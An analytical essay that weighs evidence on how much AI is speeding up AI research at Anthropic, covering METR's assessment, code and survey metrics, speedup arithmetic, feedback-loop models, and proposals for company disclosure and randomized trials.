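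The policy uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, while METR uses an average over 19 months that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would put the company further from the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

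### Code, surveys and a stopwatch

Before METR's assessment, most public evidence of a speedup consisted of code counts or opinions. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code and that the amount merged per engineer had grown eightfold. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody outside the company had audited these figures, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

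The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If an engineer spends a fifth of the week writing code, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would make the engineer only 1.25 times as fast. The engineer may also spend part of the saved time checking the AI's code.

The amount of code is somewhat more informative. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, argues that under standard economic models, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that research output depends on several inputs that can partly replace each other, and that coding has a weight of one-third. Eight times the code then doubles output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. If AI needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the increase is equivalent to only four times the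 code, and output rises by 59%. The easiest part of Kwa's argument to doubt is the assumption that the quality and wordiness of the code haven't changed.

Surveys produce larger numbers, such as the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. In Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, the average answer for the company's most capable internal model was about 12. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

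A 2025 METR trial, quoted by 3Blue1Brown, gives good reason to distrust such answers. Developers expected AI tools to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and experts forecast a cut of 38–39%, but the developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to work about 1.3 times as fast as without AI and worked 0.84 times as fast, so their forecast was too high by a factor of about 1.6. The same correction would reduce a fourfold gain to about 2.6-fold, though the bias may well have changed since.

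Sceptics cited this trial for a long time, but its finding about speed is now out of date because it tested the tools of early 2025, which couldn't do most of what agents do today. METR (2026) followed it with new data on how AI speeds up software developers. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3×, while the answers for value were between 1.4× and 2×.

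We should expect AI to increase speed more than value. If AI makes a chart in two minutes instead of an hour, someone who would never have spent the hour may make 30 charts that hardly anyone needs. Asked the same question about each date, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. They may be overestimating every figure, as the developers did, but the upward trend would be false only if they were overestimating by more each year.

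METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic should state what its leaders believe about the speedup, or leave such surveys out if it doesn't think they are informative. He would prefer a third party to question the staff, which METR has now done on a small scale.

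### What a doubling requires

AI can make researchers much more productive while speeding up their company's overall progress much less, because researchers are only one input to that progress. Cotra estimates from the overall pace of progress how much AI must be helping researchers.

Capability depends on both training compute and software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the acceleration. Let m be the overall pace compared with the old one, and q the share of progress that used to come from software. The pace of software progress must then rise by a factor of

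1 + (m − 1)/q.

If q is one half and m is 2, software must improve three times as fast. Software research depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two have equal weight and computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, labour must rise ninefold, the square of the software speedup. The table applies these assumptions to the estimates from METR's assessment.

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Research labour needed |
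|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× |
| 2.9× | 4.8× | 23× |

Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much labour. The current figure may be nearer ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. That is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but I would not treat the agreement as confirmation, because the squaring makes the result extremely sensitive. For example, the calculation turns METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the overall pace into 1.4 to 23 for labour.

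The software column bears on the argument from scarce computing power. If ρ is −1, the lower end of the economists' estimates, that argument implies that software progress can't exceed twice its old pace. Progress at 2.8 times the old pace would rule out a cap that low, provided that Anthropic's supply of experiments hadn't also sped up. It wouldn't rule out the cap of 5.7 times implied by the figure for American manufacturing.

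### Ahead of the forecasts

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. So even a well-informed forecaster seems to have been too cautious. Greenblatt's forecast was far too low if Anthropic's overall pace has doubled. But if the pace has risen to 1.4 times its earlier level and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range.

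Estimates for Anthropic have also risen over the autumn. Mowshowitz cites system cards, the documents that accompany new models, that put the speedup at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 for a later Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9 came after these. Each estimate replaces the one before, because adding newer models changes the slope of the whole period since October 2025. The rise therefore doesn't show that research sped up from one month to the next.

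AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* expresses its predictions as a progress multiplier. It estimates how long people would need without AI to get from one milestone to the next through software, and then how many times faster AI would make that work. If people would need ten years and the multiplier is 5, the step takes two years. The forecast's multipliers go as high as 2,000, and it includes a disclaimer that they depend heavily on intuition. Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of that timeline. METR's result is still far closer to the low end of the forecast's range than to the high end, even using the software figure of 2.8, which is the fairer comparison.

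### Why twice as fast is not a runaway loop

Anthropic could hold a doubled pace for years without speeding up further, and its models would then improve steadily at the new rate. By dprkay's account, METR's chart shows a rise of about 29 index points a year. At that pace, the index would gain 87 points in three years. If the pace doubled every year instead, the index would gain the same 29 points in the first year, then 58, then 116, for a total of 203.

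METR noted in July that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback in which better models speed up improvement, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Anthropic very probably has the weaker kind already, but METR's assessment doesn't show that Anthropic has the stronger kind.

In the chain-reaction model, the loop multiplies progress from outside sources, such as hiring and new chips, by 1/(1 − k), so a k of 0.5 is enough to double it. The pace then settles at the new level, and progress would die away if the outside sources stopped.

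It also allows a rough comparison with Naam, who has argued from public data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts k between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress only 11–25% faster. If AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, k is about 0.4, two to four times Naam's estimate. If the factor is 1.3, k is about 0.23, just above Naam's range. So Naam may underestimate the loop's strength and still be right that it isn't strong enough to sustain itself.

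How long a level of this kind lasts depends on k, which changes as models improve. As k grows, the speedup rises slowly at first and then steeply. A k of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 2, 0.67 gives 3, and 0.8 gives 5. Cotra adds that even a steady doubling requires AI to help more and more, because ideas get harder to find at a faster rate while the human staff grows only about as fast as before. A constant pace would therefore be evidence that AI's contribution was still increasing. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR has only one average rate from before October 2025 and one from after it, which is too little to tell whether the later rate is still rising.

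### What outsiders can see

Toner and colleagues divide useful indicators into three groups: measures of broad AI capability, benchmarks for skills used in AI research, and signs of how far automation has gone inside companies. Anyone can follow the first two for released models. But companies often use new models internally before release, so public scores arrive late. At Anthropic, data on unreleased models was needed to tell a single jump from a lasting acceleration.

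Outsiders can look for consequences instead. In August METR published a note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush that uses public counts of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an effect of language models. People value discoveries for their own sake, so these counts are less susceptible to tuning than benchmark scores. But discoveries lag behind the models that made them, and a rise in their number could reflect wider use of AI rather than faster improvement in AI.

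Revenue is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The combined rate would have risen even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had sped up. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total.

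For the third group, signs from inside companies, the public depends on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information". They note that the early transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on these indicators, and warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AISI on 30 November 2026 discusses what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of any such acceleration, and warns that AI progress could outpace the testing of capabilities and safeguards. If a company takes six months to disclose that its pace has doubled, its models will by then have made a year of progress at the old rate.

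A company could disclose a good deal without explaining its methods. If it published the yearly growth of its training compute as a ratio, outsiders could check whether bigger models explain a jump in scores. If it also published when staff first got each model, they could put released and unreleased models on one timeline. Estimates of algorithmic progress, alongside the growth in research spending, would help measure diminishing returns. Details of bottlenecks are more sensitive, but a regulator could examine them in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic.

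### The pace, the next year and a new trial

The claim that AI isn't yet speeding up research by much depends on the low end of METR's estimates. METR's current estimate is 1.9, but some reasonable methods still give estimates as low as 1.1. The claim will no longer hold once every reasonable analysis gives at least 1.5 and AI accounts for most of the increase. METR or another evaluator with access to unreleased models can measure this, while outsiders can track it later, using released models.

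It will take longer to learn whether the pace of progress keeps rising. That requires comparing the year from October 2026 with the year before it, using the same index and new tasks that models have not saturated, so there is no result yet. If progress in the second year is at least 1.5 times as fast as in the first, while chips and staff grow no faster than before, then progress is still accelerating rather than holding at a faster but steady pace. Anthropic has the data, and METR could repeat its assessment if Anthropic gives it access again.

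Any frontier company could also replace its surveys with a trial. METR's 2025 result, that developers were 19% slower with AI, is out of date, and METR has since published newer data. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI, but a company could randomly assign them either its newest model or last year's for similar projects, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which model was used. If the newest model tripled the amount of accepted research per week, the gain from one year's models would be about the size the table associates with an overall pace of 1.4. The company could publish this ratio without revealing what the projects were.
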